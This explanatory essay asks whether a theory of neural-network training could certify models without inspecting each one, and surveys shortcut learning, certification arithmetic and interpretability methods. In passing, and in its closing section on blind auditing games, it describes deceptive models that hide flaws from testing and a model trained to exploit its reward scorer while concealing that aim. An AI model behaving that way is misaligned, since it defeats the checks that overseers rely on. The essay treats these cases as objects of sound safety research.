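# Whether a predictive theory of training dynamics could replace inspecting individual trained models

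## What it would mean to certify a training process

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A developer designs a training process that adjusts the weights automatically until the network does well on a body of examples. Nobody specifies how the resulting model works internally. A developer who wants assurance about the model, for instance that it will not give dangerous medical advice, can study the training process or examine the model itself. A good enough theory of training might make that examination unnecessary, but whether it could depends on what the theory would have to establish.

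### How training sets the weights

Machine learning is a search over programs. Ajeya Cotra's *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* describes it as filling in a template. The template y = ax + b has two blanks, a and b, and each way of filling them gives a different candidate program. A neural network is a template with far more blanks, hundreds of billions in the largest models when Cotra wrote in 2021. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum (a common choice turns negative numbers into zero) and sends the results to the next layer.

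The search begins with random weights, which give useless answers. The computer runs a few examples through the network, measures the error, and calculates for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that error. It then moves every weight a little in the helpful direction and repeats the procedure with new examples, often millions of times. The name for this is stochastic gradient descent. In its simplest form, one step is

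θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t)),

where θ is the list of weights, L the measure of error (the *loss*), ∇L the list of slopes and η the step size.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, divide a training set-up into architecture, data, task and learning rule, and point out that all four can be observed. Researchers can also record every weight at every step. According to the paper, prediction is difficult because the process is complex, not because any part of it is hidden.

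The *recipe*, R, consists of those four components and the order of the training stages, all of which the developer fixes before training starts. Language models go through *pretraining*, a long first stage of learning from broad data, and then *post-training*, which combines fine-tuning on selected examples with reinforcement learning. A late stage can have effects well outside its subject. For example, fine-tuning on narrowly flawed data can lead to broad bad behaviour, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*.

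The *seed*, s, is what the recipe leaves to chance. Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) trained the same language models repeatedly to see how much chance matters. In their paper, *PolyPythias*, the seed covers the starting weights and the order of the data. A *run* is one execution of a recipe, and it produces one trained model, T(R, s).

### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose a developer wants a network to sort pictures into two classes, red triangles and blue squares. A network that responds only to colour will label all the training pictures correctly, and so will one that responds only to shape. But the two would label a blue triangle differently. The training data contain no blue triangles, so such a picture is *out of distribution*, meaning it is a kind of input that training did not cover.

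In Cotra's example, people who see several red objects of one shape and learn that they are called "thneebs" expect the next thneeb to have the same shape, whereas networks usually go by colour. Neither reading is a logical error, because the examples support both. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, makes a stronger claim in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, saying that networks always learn the colour rule.

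In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) ran a version of this as an experiment. They built training sets of simple figures in which colour, shape, size and orientation all agreed with the label, so any one of them was enough to predict it. They then tested the trained networks on figures where the features disagreed. Networks of three quite different architectures all followed colour, and nearly 100% of their answers matched it. For two of the architectures, answers matched each of the other features a third of the time, which is chance for three classes. The ranking of features held over ten random starts. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, the networks followed size.

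Scimeca and colleagues also describe the weight settings that implement the colour rule and those that implement the shape rule as two non-overlapping sets inside the larger set that fits the training data. This is *underspecification*, which means that many different models fit the training data and pass the same tests. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found it in production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records.

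Something besides the data must therefore determine which model training produces. This is *inductive bias*, a learning process's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, gives the example of someone who logs their energy level for a few days, joins the points with straight lines and extends the outermost lines forever. The curve fits the log perfectly, but it predicts that the person's energy will eventually fall without limit. More data won't fix this, because the method cannot produce a cycle.

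There are several explanations for why networks favour colour, and it is not clear that they are equivalent. Scimeca and colleagues found that colour-rule solutions fill a far larger volume of weight space, which they connect with colour having a shorter description than shape. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) traces the effect to variance. Networks first learn the features along which the raw data vary most, and colour accounted for about 25% of the variance in a set of red and green handwritten digits. Hermann and colleagues, in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), use *availability* for whatever makes a network more likely to use a feature than its statistical value would warrant, and they found that deeper networks show more of this bias.

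*Singular learning theory*, a Bayesian theory of how models such as neural networks trade accuracy against complexity, puts the trade into a formula. As Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) set out in *You Are What You Eat*, the solution that wins after n examples is roughly the one with the lowest value of

n·ℓ + λ·log n,

where ℓ is the average error on the data and λ measures the solution's complexity. If the colour rule and the shape rule fit equally well, their first terms are equal and the simpler rule wins. The formula describes Bayesian inference, and gradient descent need not land on the solution that Bayesian inference favours.

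Hubinger's "always" is too strong. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It matched objects by shape rather than colour 68% of the time on one set of probe images and 97% on another. So the bias depends on the whole training process, including the data.

The order of training stages alone can change whether a network relies on shape or texture. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, trained a small network to recognise shapes overlaid with textures that usually matched the label. It scored 89.4% on test images with the same pattern and 5.6% on images where texture and shape conflicted. The same architecture, trained on random textures first, scored 87.7% and 81.2%,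 so a test using only the first kind of image would have ranked it slightly below the network that failed on the second.

The final model may depend on chance as well as on the recipe. *Path dependence* is the degree to which the final model depends on the route a training run took. When it is low, all runs of one recipe reach essentially the same solution, but when it is high, they can produce very different models with the same score. There are signs of this even in Ritter and colleagues' work, where models trained from 15 different seeds had nearly identical accuracy but noticeably different strengths of shape preference.

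### Certifying a recipe and certifying a model

To *certify* is to justify the claim that a model's chance of unacceptable behaviour is below a stated limit. The limit is a policy choice. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which adapts the structured safety arguments of other industries to AI, gives 0.1% as an example limit on the chance that a system causes a catastrophe while in use, and recommends lower limits for worse outcomes.

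Certifying the process is a claim about seeds:

Pr over s [ T(R, s) is unacceptable ] ≤ δ.

A developer who establishes this with δ = 0.001 knows before any run that the chance of it producing a bad model is at most one in a thousand. Certifying a model instead means gathering evidence about the one T(R, s) the developer intends to release. The bound over seeds applies to that model only if the developer releases whatever the run produces. If the developer trains ten models and releases the one with the best test score, the chance that it is bad can only be bounded at one in a hundred, unless the theory also covers the selection step.

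Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed guarantees of nearly this form. They require Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, where D is the data, a is the learning algorithm, a(D) is the resulting model, and g is a measure of misbehaviour that is above zero when the model is unacceptable. The probability is over the draw of the data instead of the seed, but the condition still applies to the algorithm and not to any one model. In their demonstration on records of 43,303 students, the algorithm predicted university grades while keeping the average errors for men and women within 0.05 of each other, with about 95% probability.

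This precedent is limited. The guarantee comes from standard statistical tests that the algorithm applies to data, not from a theory of how training unfolds. Someone also has to define g, which is easy for a gap in grade predictions but hard for most of what people fear from advanced systems.

Evidence for a certificate can come from three sources. One is *theory of the process*, which predicts from R what T(R, s) will be like across seeds. One candidate is *learning mechanics*, the physics-like theory that Simon and colleagues propose for measurable quantities of training. It emphasizes accurate average-case predictions over worst-case bounds. This leaves a gap, because δ concerns the worst models.

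*Behavioural testing* means evaluating a model by its outputs alone. D'Amour and colleagues recommend a demanding version, the stress test, in which evaluators score the model separately on different subgroups, test it on a different kind of input, or change one feature of an input and observe the output. *Inspection*, or interpretability, means examining a trained model's weights or internal activity to learn how it computes.

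In the example of the red triangles and blue squares, a theory would predict the colour rule from the training recipe, a test would present a blue triangle, and an inspection would search the network for a component that responds to redness. The test takes the least work, but it works only if somebody thinks to try a blue triangle. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue against relying on tests for much the same reason, because two networks can perform equally well but compute their answers in different ways, and so behave differently on inputs that no evaluator tried.

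Other industries also distinguish process from product, and they check both. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Guidance for Industry* on drug manufacture says that testing finished products is not enough by itself and that manufacturers must build quality in at every step, but it does not tell them to stop testing. For aviation software that learns from data, the European Union's safety agency and a company working with it (EASA and Daedalean, 2021) list verifying the learning process and verifying the finished model as separate steps.

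### Rare models and rare behaviours

Showing that few seeds produce a bad model requires different evidence from showing that a given model behaves badly on few inputs, even when the overall failure rate is the same.

Suppose one training run in a thousand produces a model that fails on a tenth of all requests, and every other run produces a flawless one. The failure rate averaged over runs and requests is 1 in 10,000. A hundred test requests would almost certainly reveal the bad model, and retraining with a new seed would almost certainly produce a flawless one. Suppose instead that every run produces a model that fails on one request in 10,000. The average is the same, but a thousand test requests would have about a 90% chance of finding no failures, and retraining with a new seed would not help because every model has the flaw.

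Clymer and colleagues call inputs "black swans" if they cause catastrophic behaviour and are too rare to appear in an evaluation but common enough to appear in use. A deceptive model, which behaves well in training only because that serves some other goal, would be even harder to detect, since its failures might never occur during testing.

The certificate therefore needs a separate limit for what counts as "unacceptable", such as failure on more than one request in a million. A theory could tightly bound the share of models that fail often without giving useful information about those that fail rarely.

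### What an inspection is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that a training recipe produces a bad model in 1 run out of 20, and that an inspection method catches 80% of bad models and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. Of 1,000 runs, 50 produce bad models, of which inspection flags 40 and passes 10. It also flags 95 of the 950 good models and passes 855. About 1.2% of the models that pass are therefore bad (10 of 865), compared with about 30% of those flagged (40 of 135). A developer who accepts at most a 2% chance that a released model is bad would release a model that passes and hold back one that is flagged, so the inspection is worth doing.

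Now suppose theory establishes in advance that the recipe gives a bad model once in a million runs. Ten million runs would contain 10 bad models, and inspection would flag 8 of them along with about a million good ones. A flag would raise the risk only to about eight in a million, so the developer would release the model anyway. Theory could replace inspection in exactly this sense, by showing beforehand that the risk is so low that no likely inspection result would change the decision.

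A flag from this method multiplies the odds of a bad model by 8 (80% over 10%), and a pass multiplies them by two ninths (20% over 90%). With a limit of 0.1%, the outcome looks like this:

| Risk before inspection | After a pass | After a flag | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1.2% | 30% | Hold back either way |
| 1 in 500 | 0.04% | 1.6% | Depends on the inspection |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00002% | 0.0008% | Release either way |

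Inspection matters at this limit only when the prior risk lies between about 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 220. A weak theory that lowered a recipe's prior risk from 1 in 20 to 1 in 500 would make inspection more useful.

The width of that band depends on how accurate the inspection is. If a method still caught 80% of bad models but wrongly flagged only one good model in a million, a flag would raise a one-in-a-million risk to 44%, which no developer could ignore. If bad models concealed their flaws, a method might flag them no more often than good ones, and its results would be uninformative at any level of risk.

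The calculation also assumes that the theory's figure is correct. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 1% chance that the theory is wrong about this recipe, in which case the true rate is 1 in 20. The risk before inspection is then about 1 in 2,000, and a flag raises it to 0.4%, four times the limit. The risk after a flag would stay within the limit only if the developer were at least 99.75% sure of the theory.

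## The case that a theory of training could be enough

A theory could replace inspection only if it predicted that a training recipe had very low risk and gave the developer good reason to trust that prediction. No existing theory does that. One reason to expect such a theory is that people wrote the rule that updates a neural network, so theorists don't have to infer it from observation, as biologists do with the laws of a cell. Experiments are also easy to repeat, so theorists can find out quickly when they are wrong.

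A system can follow simple, explicit rules and still be too chaotic to predict. Simon and colleagues therefore base their case for learning mechanics on five lines of evidence that training is regular. Mathematicians can solve some simplified networks exactly. Large networks become simpler in certain limits, such as infinite width. Some measured quantities obey simple laws. Theory can explain some of the settings that engineers otherwise tune by trial and error. Similar behaviour appears in networks with different architectures and data.

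### Patterns in order of strength

A *deep linear network* is a neural network without the nonlinear functions:

f(x) = W_L ⋯ W_2 W_1 x,

where each W is a matrix of weights. It can compute nothing that a single matrix could not, but it learns differently, because its weights multiply one another. Simon and colleagues take their main example from Saxe and colleagues, who in 2014 broke the relation between inputs and correct outputs into separate patterns, each with a strength s. Under idealised conditions (uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, very small steps, starting weights that line up with the patterns) the network learns each pattern independently of the rest. In a two-layer network whose layers start out balanced, the amount u that it has learned of a pattern obeys

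du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Learning is slow while u is small, speeds up, and stops at u = s. Take two patterns with strengths s = 4 and s = 1, both starting at u = 0.01. At time 0.75, the network has learned half of the strong pattern but only 4% of the weak one. It has learned half of the weak pattern by time 2.3. A one-layer network would learn both at the same relative speed, so the ordering comes from depth.

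If u starts ten times smaller, the halfway points move to about 1.0 and 3.5, but the order and the end result stay the same. The seed therefore affects only the timing here, which is what someone hoping to certify a training recipe would want.

Real networks are nonlinear and do not start out aligned with the patterns in their data. They still often learn simple functions before complex ones, which suggests that the solvable model describes something general. But no one has a general solvable model of networks that are both deep and nonlinear, and Simon and colleagues put finding one first among their open problems.

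Theorists can also simplify training by studying networks in the limit of infinite width. As a network gets wider, they have to shrink its starting weights to keep its signals from growing without bound, and how fast they shrink them determines which of two regimes results. In the *lazy* regime, each weight hardly moves, but the many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. Training then reduces to a kind of linear regression, and theory can predict the test error accurately. In the *rich* regime, the network's internal features adapt to the data.

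Ordinary finite networks show the same split. In one demonstration, researchers trained a network of 200 neurons to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the directions of the three neurons. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell. The multiplier alone determined whether the network learned features. The lazy regime is easier to solve, but most practical tasks need the rich one.

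### Laws that hold for large networks

*Scaling laws* are the best-known regularity in large models. Within one family of architectures, the loss on test data falls as a power of the computing used, the amount of data and the number of weights. For the number of weights N, the law has the form

L(N) = A·N^(−α),

where A and α are constants that researchers fit to measurements. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with a million weights has a loss of 4.0 and one with ten million has a loss of 3.2. Each tenfold increase multiplies the loss by 0.8, so the law predicts 2.56 at a hundred million weights and about 2.05 at a billion. The developer knows roughly how well the large model will predict before paying to train it.

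However, the fit needs those small runs because no theory can yet reliably derive α from the data and the architecture in realistic settings, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge. The law also predicts only the loss, so a developer with a perfect forecast would still not know whether a network will learn the colour rule or the shape rule.

A less familiar law concerns *sharpness*, the steepest curvature of the loss around the current weights. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature h, a gradient descent step of size η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. In experiments that used the whole training set for each step, sharpness rose to about 2/η, or 200 for a step size of 0.01, and then stayed near that value. This happened with three architectures trained on the same image collection, so here the training recipe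 determines a measurable property of the network in advance.

The theory has been most useful to engineers in choosing *hyperparameters*, the settings of a recipe such as step size and batch size. Under the usual conventions the best step size gets smaller as a network gets wider, and searching for it on a very large model is expensive. *Maximal update parameterization*, or μP, separates the two effects by writing the step size as

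η = η₀ · width^c,

with similar formulas for other settings. Theorists then work out the exponents. Every choice that neither explodes nor leaves the network unchanged leads, at infinite width, to the lazy regime or the rich one, and μP is the choice that keeps features changing.

Engineers can therefore tune η₀ on a narrow model, which takes less compute to train, and reuse that value on a wide one. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment on transformers, the architecture behind most language models, in which the best step size fell as width increased under the standard convention but stayed nearly constant under μP. The mathematics strictly applies only in the limit of infinite width, and it does not fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths.

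Engineers have used a theory to predict which findings from small models would carry over to large ones, which is encouraging for certification. But this works for the training setting that gives the lowest loss, and a developer worried about dangerous advice needs a different kind of finding to carry over.

### When the simpler solution wins

To predict which rule a network will learn, a theory needs an account of inductive bias, and the most common proposal is a preference for simple solutions. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) calls this a *soft inductive bias* because it favours some solutions without ruling out the others.

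Wilson's running example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of x. If the penalty doubles with each power, a coefficient on x¹⁰ is penalized 512 times as much as an equal coefficient on x. When the data lie on a straight line, many 15th-order polynomials pass through every point, but the line has the lowest penalty. Wilson fitted a polynomial with this kind of penalty to three problems with varying amounts of data. It did at least as well as both a second-order polynomial and a 15th-order one without the penalty.

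This helps explain why networks with far more weights than training examples can do well on new data. The analogy is incomplete because nobody has written down the neural network's equivalent of the penalty Wilson gave for the polynomial.

Singular learning theory comes closer to supplying one, with its trade between average loss ℓ and complexity λ (the *local learning coefficient*). In Bayesian learning every setting of the weights has some probability, which falls exponentially with its total error on the data. The probability of a whole region of settings depends on how well its best point fits and on how many nearby settings fit almost as well. As Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues explain, the sum that decides between solutions is, when n is large, approximately the region's *free energy*, the negative logarithm of its probability up to a constant:

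F ≈ n·ℓ + λ·ln n.

The second term arises because settings must fit more precisely to remain among the best as data accumulate, and the volume of settings that fit well enough shrinks roughly as n^(−λ). A simple solution has a low λ because it sits in a broad basin, where this volume shrinks slowly. In an ordinary statistical model, each free parameter adds one half to λ.

The formula implies that Bayesian learning can favor a simpler but less accurate solution. Suppose a more complex solution has a loss lower by 0.001 and a λ higher by 10. Its better fit outweighs its added complexity only when 0.001·n exceeds 10·ln n, which happens once n passes about 117,000.

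| Examples (n) | Advantage of the complex solution in fit | Its disadvantage in complexity | More probable solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 92 | Simple, overwhelmingly |
| 100,000 | 100 | 115 | Simple, by over 3 million to 1 |
| 117,000 | 117 | 117 | About even |
| 130,000 | 130 | 118 | Complex, by about 200,000 to 1 |

The change is abrupt. Training on 100,000 examples would almost certainly produce the simple solution, while training on 30% more would almost certainly produce the accurate one. The crossover point also depends heavily on the gap in loss. If the gap were 0.0001 instead of 0.001, the crossover would come at about 1.4 million examples. If the two solutions fitted the data equally well, there would be no crossover, and more data of the same kind would never help.

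Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues see a danger here, since the simple solution might be a crude version of what the developer wanted. A developer who knew ℓ and λ for the intended solution and its likely rivals could also use the same calculation to work out how much data to collect. But λ is specific to each solution, so the developer would need to know the rivals in advance, and nobody may have thought of the most worrying one.

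The formula also makes assumptions that ordinary training does not meet. It assumes independent examples and a large n, and it leaves out smaller terms. If those terms differed by 5 between the two solutions, the crossover above would move by about 5,000 examples. Gradient descent is not Bayesian, since it follows one path from one starting point instead of considering all possible weights. In reinforcement learning, the examples are not independent, because the model's actions help produce them.

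Some evidence suggests that gradient descent follows a similar course anyway. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which Carroll and colleagues trained transformers to solve regression problems from examples in their input. The networks first approached a general solution with a lower estimated λ, then settled on a memorising solution with a higher one. More training steps seemed to have the effect that more examples have in the formula. This matches the predicted order, but it does not show that the formula can forecast when a given network will switch.

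### Gradient descent and random sampling

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) is the most direct test of whether training behaves like Bayesian learning. It compares training with drawing weights at random and keeping only the draws that label every training example correctly. If both procedures produce each kind of network equally often, the path gradient descent takes hardly matters, and a developer could in principle calculate how results vary across random seeds without training anything.

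Their main experiment used a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, which learned from 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. The researchers trained it up to a million times from different random starts and recorded how each trained network labelled the same 100 test images. They counted two networks as computing the same function if all 100 labels agreed. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets of labels, yet a few tens of them accounted for 90% of the training runs. The same few sets dominated the random sampling, and their frequencies under gradient descent and random sampling typically agreed to within a factor of ten. Average test error was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for random sampling.

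Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for other architectures, several variants of gradient descent, and data that included clothing images and film reviews. They concluded that the main bias towards simple functions is present in the network before training, and that gradient descent adds smaller corrections, which depend on settings such as batch size.

If that conclusion held for the systems people want to certify, it would be the best support available for relying on theory alone. Several things stand in the way:

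- The researchers did not sample real networks at random, because almost no random draw would fit 10,000 images. They used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches Bayesian networks exactly only at infinite width. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, object that this kind of approximation does not directly apply to finite, practical networks.
- All the tasks had two classes, and the test sets had at most about 100 items. Networks that agree on 100 ordinary images may disagree on unusual ones. In the example of the red triangles and blue squares, a colour network and a shape network would count as the same function.
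- About 2.3% of the training runs ended in functions that never appeared in the million random samples. That is a small discrepancy for explaining why networks generalise, but it is 23 times a risk limit of one in a thousand.

The gap is worse for the functions that matter most for a certificate. The Gaussian process can assign a probability to a very bad function even when that probability is too small to check by training, because a million runs will not produce one. Mingard and colleagues say they can only conjecture that gradient descent follows the same pattern across the whole range of errors.

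They also tried the *neural tangent kernel*, a theory that describes gradient descent in the lazy regime. Ten million samples from it missed functions that accounted for about a third of the actual training runs. So a theory that is exact in its own limit can still poorly predict how often an ordinary network learns a particular function.

Later results on real, finite networks are mixed. Much of this work concerns the *volume hypothesis*, which *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) defines as the idea that, apart from the loss, the relative volumes of regions of weight space mainly determine what gradient descent finds. The paper calls the simplest version unrealistically strong. Earlier experiments had conflicting results. Peleg and Hein drew weights at random until they fitted up to 32 training examples, and the resulting networks did worse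 than trained ones. Yang and colleagues used a method from molecular physics on larger training sets and often found that networks at least as accurate as trained ones took up most of the volume.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They built small image classifiers whose weights could only be +1 or −1, and estimated how many weight settings gave each combination of training and test accuracy for training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. The advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew, which would reconcile the two earlier results. This also suggests that the path gradient descent takes might matter less with larger training sets, though language models are trained on vastly more data than 600 images.

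A network's width and depth may matter as well as its data. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves for a simple setting that random sampling generalises worse as a network gets wider and better as it gets deeper. A developer would need to know which effect dominates in their network before assuming that volume in parameter space determines the outcome.

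### What different networks have in common

A theory of training would be much easier to build if different networks became similar through training, and some do. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with different architectures that turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. Other researchers have compared *representations*, the lists of numbers inside a network that stand for each input. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world, even when they are trained on different kinds of data.

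The strength of the evidence depends on how similarity is measured. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that the width and depth of large models inflate the usual scores. Wider networks represent each input with a longer list of numbers, and some measures give longer lists higher scores even when the lists are unrelated. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, so a deeper network has more chances to get a high score by luck. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which image went with which text, recomputing the score, and counting only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

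Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching text. One popular measure, linear CKA, compares the overall geometry of two representations. Its scores correlated with the language models' capability at 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after. Another measure counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours in one model are also neighbours in the other. Its correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are close together, but not on the overall geometry or even on the distances between neighbours.

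You, Jang and colleagues disputed part of this in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026). They argued that the comparison had changed two things at once, because the local measure depended only on which items were related, while the global measures also depended on numerical distances. To separate the two, they linked all the items in each model into a *minimum spanning tree*, the network with the smallest total length that connects everything, and counted the links that two models shared. This overall structure also became more similar in more capable models, even after the correction. When they also required the lengths of the shared links to match, the trend flattened, both locally and globally.

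Models therefore seem increasingly alike in which things they treat as related, but much less alike in how far apart they place them. This helps a theorist, because behaviour that many systems share should depend on what they have in common, not on the details of each. It helps a developer much less, because two models might both place a question about poisons next to a question about antidotes, and one might answer the poisons question while the other refused. These comparisons also show a trend across models, which does not limit how far a single run can depart from it.

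### From averages to a certificate

A theory that predicts averages could reasonably be trusted if the properties that matter for safety were sums over many nearly independent parts of a network, because such sums rarely fall far from their average. The number of heads in a million fair coin tosses is almost always within 1% of half a million, even though no single toss is predictable. Physicists use the same effect to predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. If safety properties behaved this way, an accurate prediction of the average would also give a tight bound on how often a trained model fell far from it.

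Some quantities may well work like this, plausibly including the loss on a large test set. The choice between two rules might be more like a single coin toss. If a network that learns the bad rule has the same loss as one that learns the good rule, the average loss will be the same whether one run in 20 learns the bad rule or one in a million. A certificate requires that frequency, so the theory would have to predict it directly, and none of the successes of learning mechanics so far is a prediction of that kind.

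The closest thing to a certificate among these results is a bound that Wilson uses to explain generalisation. For an error rate between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n independent training examples,

expected error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where P(h) is the weight that the analyst assigned to model h before seeing the data. Simpler models get more weight, and the compressed size of the model gives a usable value. Suppose a model compresses to a million bits, makes no errors on ten million training examples, and δ is 0.001. The bound then says that its expected error is at most about 19%. Lowering that to 0.1% would take roughly 350 billion examples.

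More data or better compression would tighten the bound, but it would still cover only average error on inputs like those in training. A network that had learned the colour rule would do extremely well by this standard, because the rule is simple and fits the data perfectly. The calculation also uses the file size of the trained model, so it depends on more than the training recipe.

Simon and colleagues want a theory that describes coarse statistics of training, with explicit limits on where it applies. They compare a theory of everything in a network to a map as large as the world. They expect interpretability to continue alongside their theory, partly because they think learning mechanics works at too low a level to answer questions of meaning by itself. This limitation matters for certification because deciding what is unacceptable nearly always involves questions of meaning. A theory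 can predict sharpness from the step size, but there is no agreed formula for dangerous medical advice that could replace sharpness in the equations.

They also list as an open question whether deep learning minimises some precise notion of complexity, and if so which one. Different notions can give different answers for the same task. Computing the millionth digit of pi is simple if complexity means the length of the shortest program, but far from simple if it means the size of the circuit that does the calculation. Until theorists know which notion applies to a given training recipe, a developer cannot use the claim that training prefers simple solutions to determine whether the simplest one is safe.

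Simon and colleagues expect a theory to resolve questions like this one within about a decade, and they think a first-principles account of large language models will take considerable time. In the meantime, they hope for theories of individual parts of training, like the one that produced μP.

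## The case for inspecting every trained model

Developers will keep releasing models while theorists work on a full theory of training. Some researchers think developers should inspect each model even if theorists complete that theory. The theory would have to be right before training starts, whereas an inspection can reveal a problem while there is still time to fix it.

### Training stories

Evan Hubinger asks anyone who trains a model to write a *training story*, an account of what training will produce and why. The *training goal* describes how the finished model should work internally and why any model that works that way would be safe. The *training rationale* gives reasons to expect training to produce such a model. It covers the constraints that every outcome of training must satisfy and the nudges that make the intended outcome more likely.

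Suppose a developer wants the network in the example of the red triangles and blue squares to respond to edges and corners and ignore colour. The main constraint is that the network must label the training pictures correctly, but a network that goes by colour does that too. Which one the developer gets therefore depends entirely on which feature training tends to favour. A developer who wrongly assumed that training favours shape would see it go smoothly and end up with a colour network.

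On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger explained why the goal should describe internals and not just behaviour. Gradient descent changes a network's internals, and its inductive biases favour some arrangements over others. It is therefore hard to estimate how likely training is to produce, for example, a model that searches for ways to reach a goal, unless we first know what such a model looks like inside.

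The nudge can rest on inductive bias, on inspection or on both. Hubinger considers arguments from inductive bias promising but prefers inspection because it provides feedback during training. A developer who inspects the network halfway through and finds that it responds to redness can stop and add blue triangles to the training data. A rationale based on inductive bias alone includes no step that would reveal the mistake. Hubinger thinks understanding a model's internal reasoning is probably the only plausible way to become highly confident that a training process is safe.

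The value of this feedback depends on how the developer uses it. In the earlier illustration, about 1.2% of the models that passed inspection were bad. That figure holds if the developer discards every flagged model and starts again with a new seed. But if the developer keeps training a flagged model until the flag disappears, the figure may not hold, because the extra training might remove whatever the tool detects without fixing the fault.

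Underspecification is another reason to look inside a trained model, because a developer cannot tell from a passing score which of many possible models training has produced. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar argument about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Developers can discover a jailbreak only by finding a prompt that works. Amodei hopes that looking inside models will let developers block jailbreaks systematically and bound the errors a model could make.

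### How the main methods work

Most inspection methods start from *activations*, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes an input. Below, h stands for the list of activations at one layer.

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. To build one for redness, researchers run red and blue pictures through the network, record h for each, and fit

p(red) = σ(w·h + b),

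where w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ converts any number into a probability. They then try the probe on new pictures. If it succeeds, the layer contains information about colour, but the network may not use that information. To show that it does, researchers have to remove the direction w from the activations and check whether the network's answers change. Someone also has to think of redness first, because a probe can find only what its builders labelled.

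A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It rewrites h as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary of *features*:

z = ReLU(A·h + a), ĥ = B·z + c,

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If h has 4,000 entries, z might have 100,000. Researchers choose A, B, a and c to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + β·Σzᵢ.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features, so most entries of z end up at zero. Researchers, sometimes using a language model, then look at the inputs that activate each feature most strongly and give it a name such as "red object". The name is a guess from examples, and whatever the reconstruction leaves out remains unexplained. A sparse autoencoder can therefore suggest what a model represents, including things nobody thought to look for, but it cannot show that the model does not represent something.

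*Circuit tracing* follows the steps that lead a network to one answer. Researchers replace some of the network's layers with *transcoders*, which are sparse imitations that predict a layer's output from its input. They then calculate each active feature's contribution to each later feature, which is roughly its activation times the strength of the connection. If a redness feature has an activation of 3 and a connection of 0.5 to the label "triangle", it adds 1.5 to that label's score. Removing the small contributions leaves a diagram of how the imitation reached its answer. Researchers can test the diagram by suppressing the redness feature in the real network and checking whether the label changes. If it does, they have good evidence about how the network labels that image, though it may handle another image differently.

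*Model diffing* compares a model before and after fine-tuning. In one version, researchers run the same texts through both models, subtract one set of activations from the other, and look for words or topics that match the difference. This can show what fine-tuning changed, but not problems the earlier model already had. In 2025, Minder and colleagues gave an AI agent these differences, and it inferred the subject of the fine-tuning data significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

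### Blind audits

The most direct evidence about these methods comes from *auditing games*, in which one group plants a fault in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. That is encouraging, but inspection may not explain all of the success, because some methods in the 2025 study used only the model's outputs, such as prompting it to write the user's next message instead of its own.

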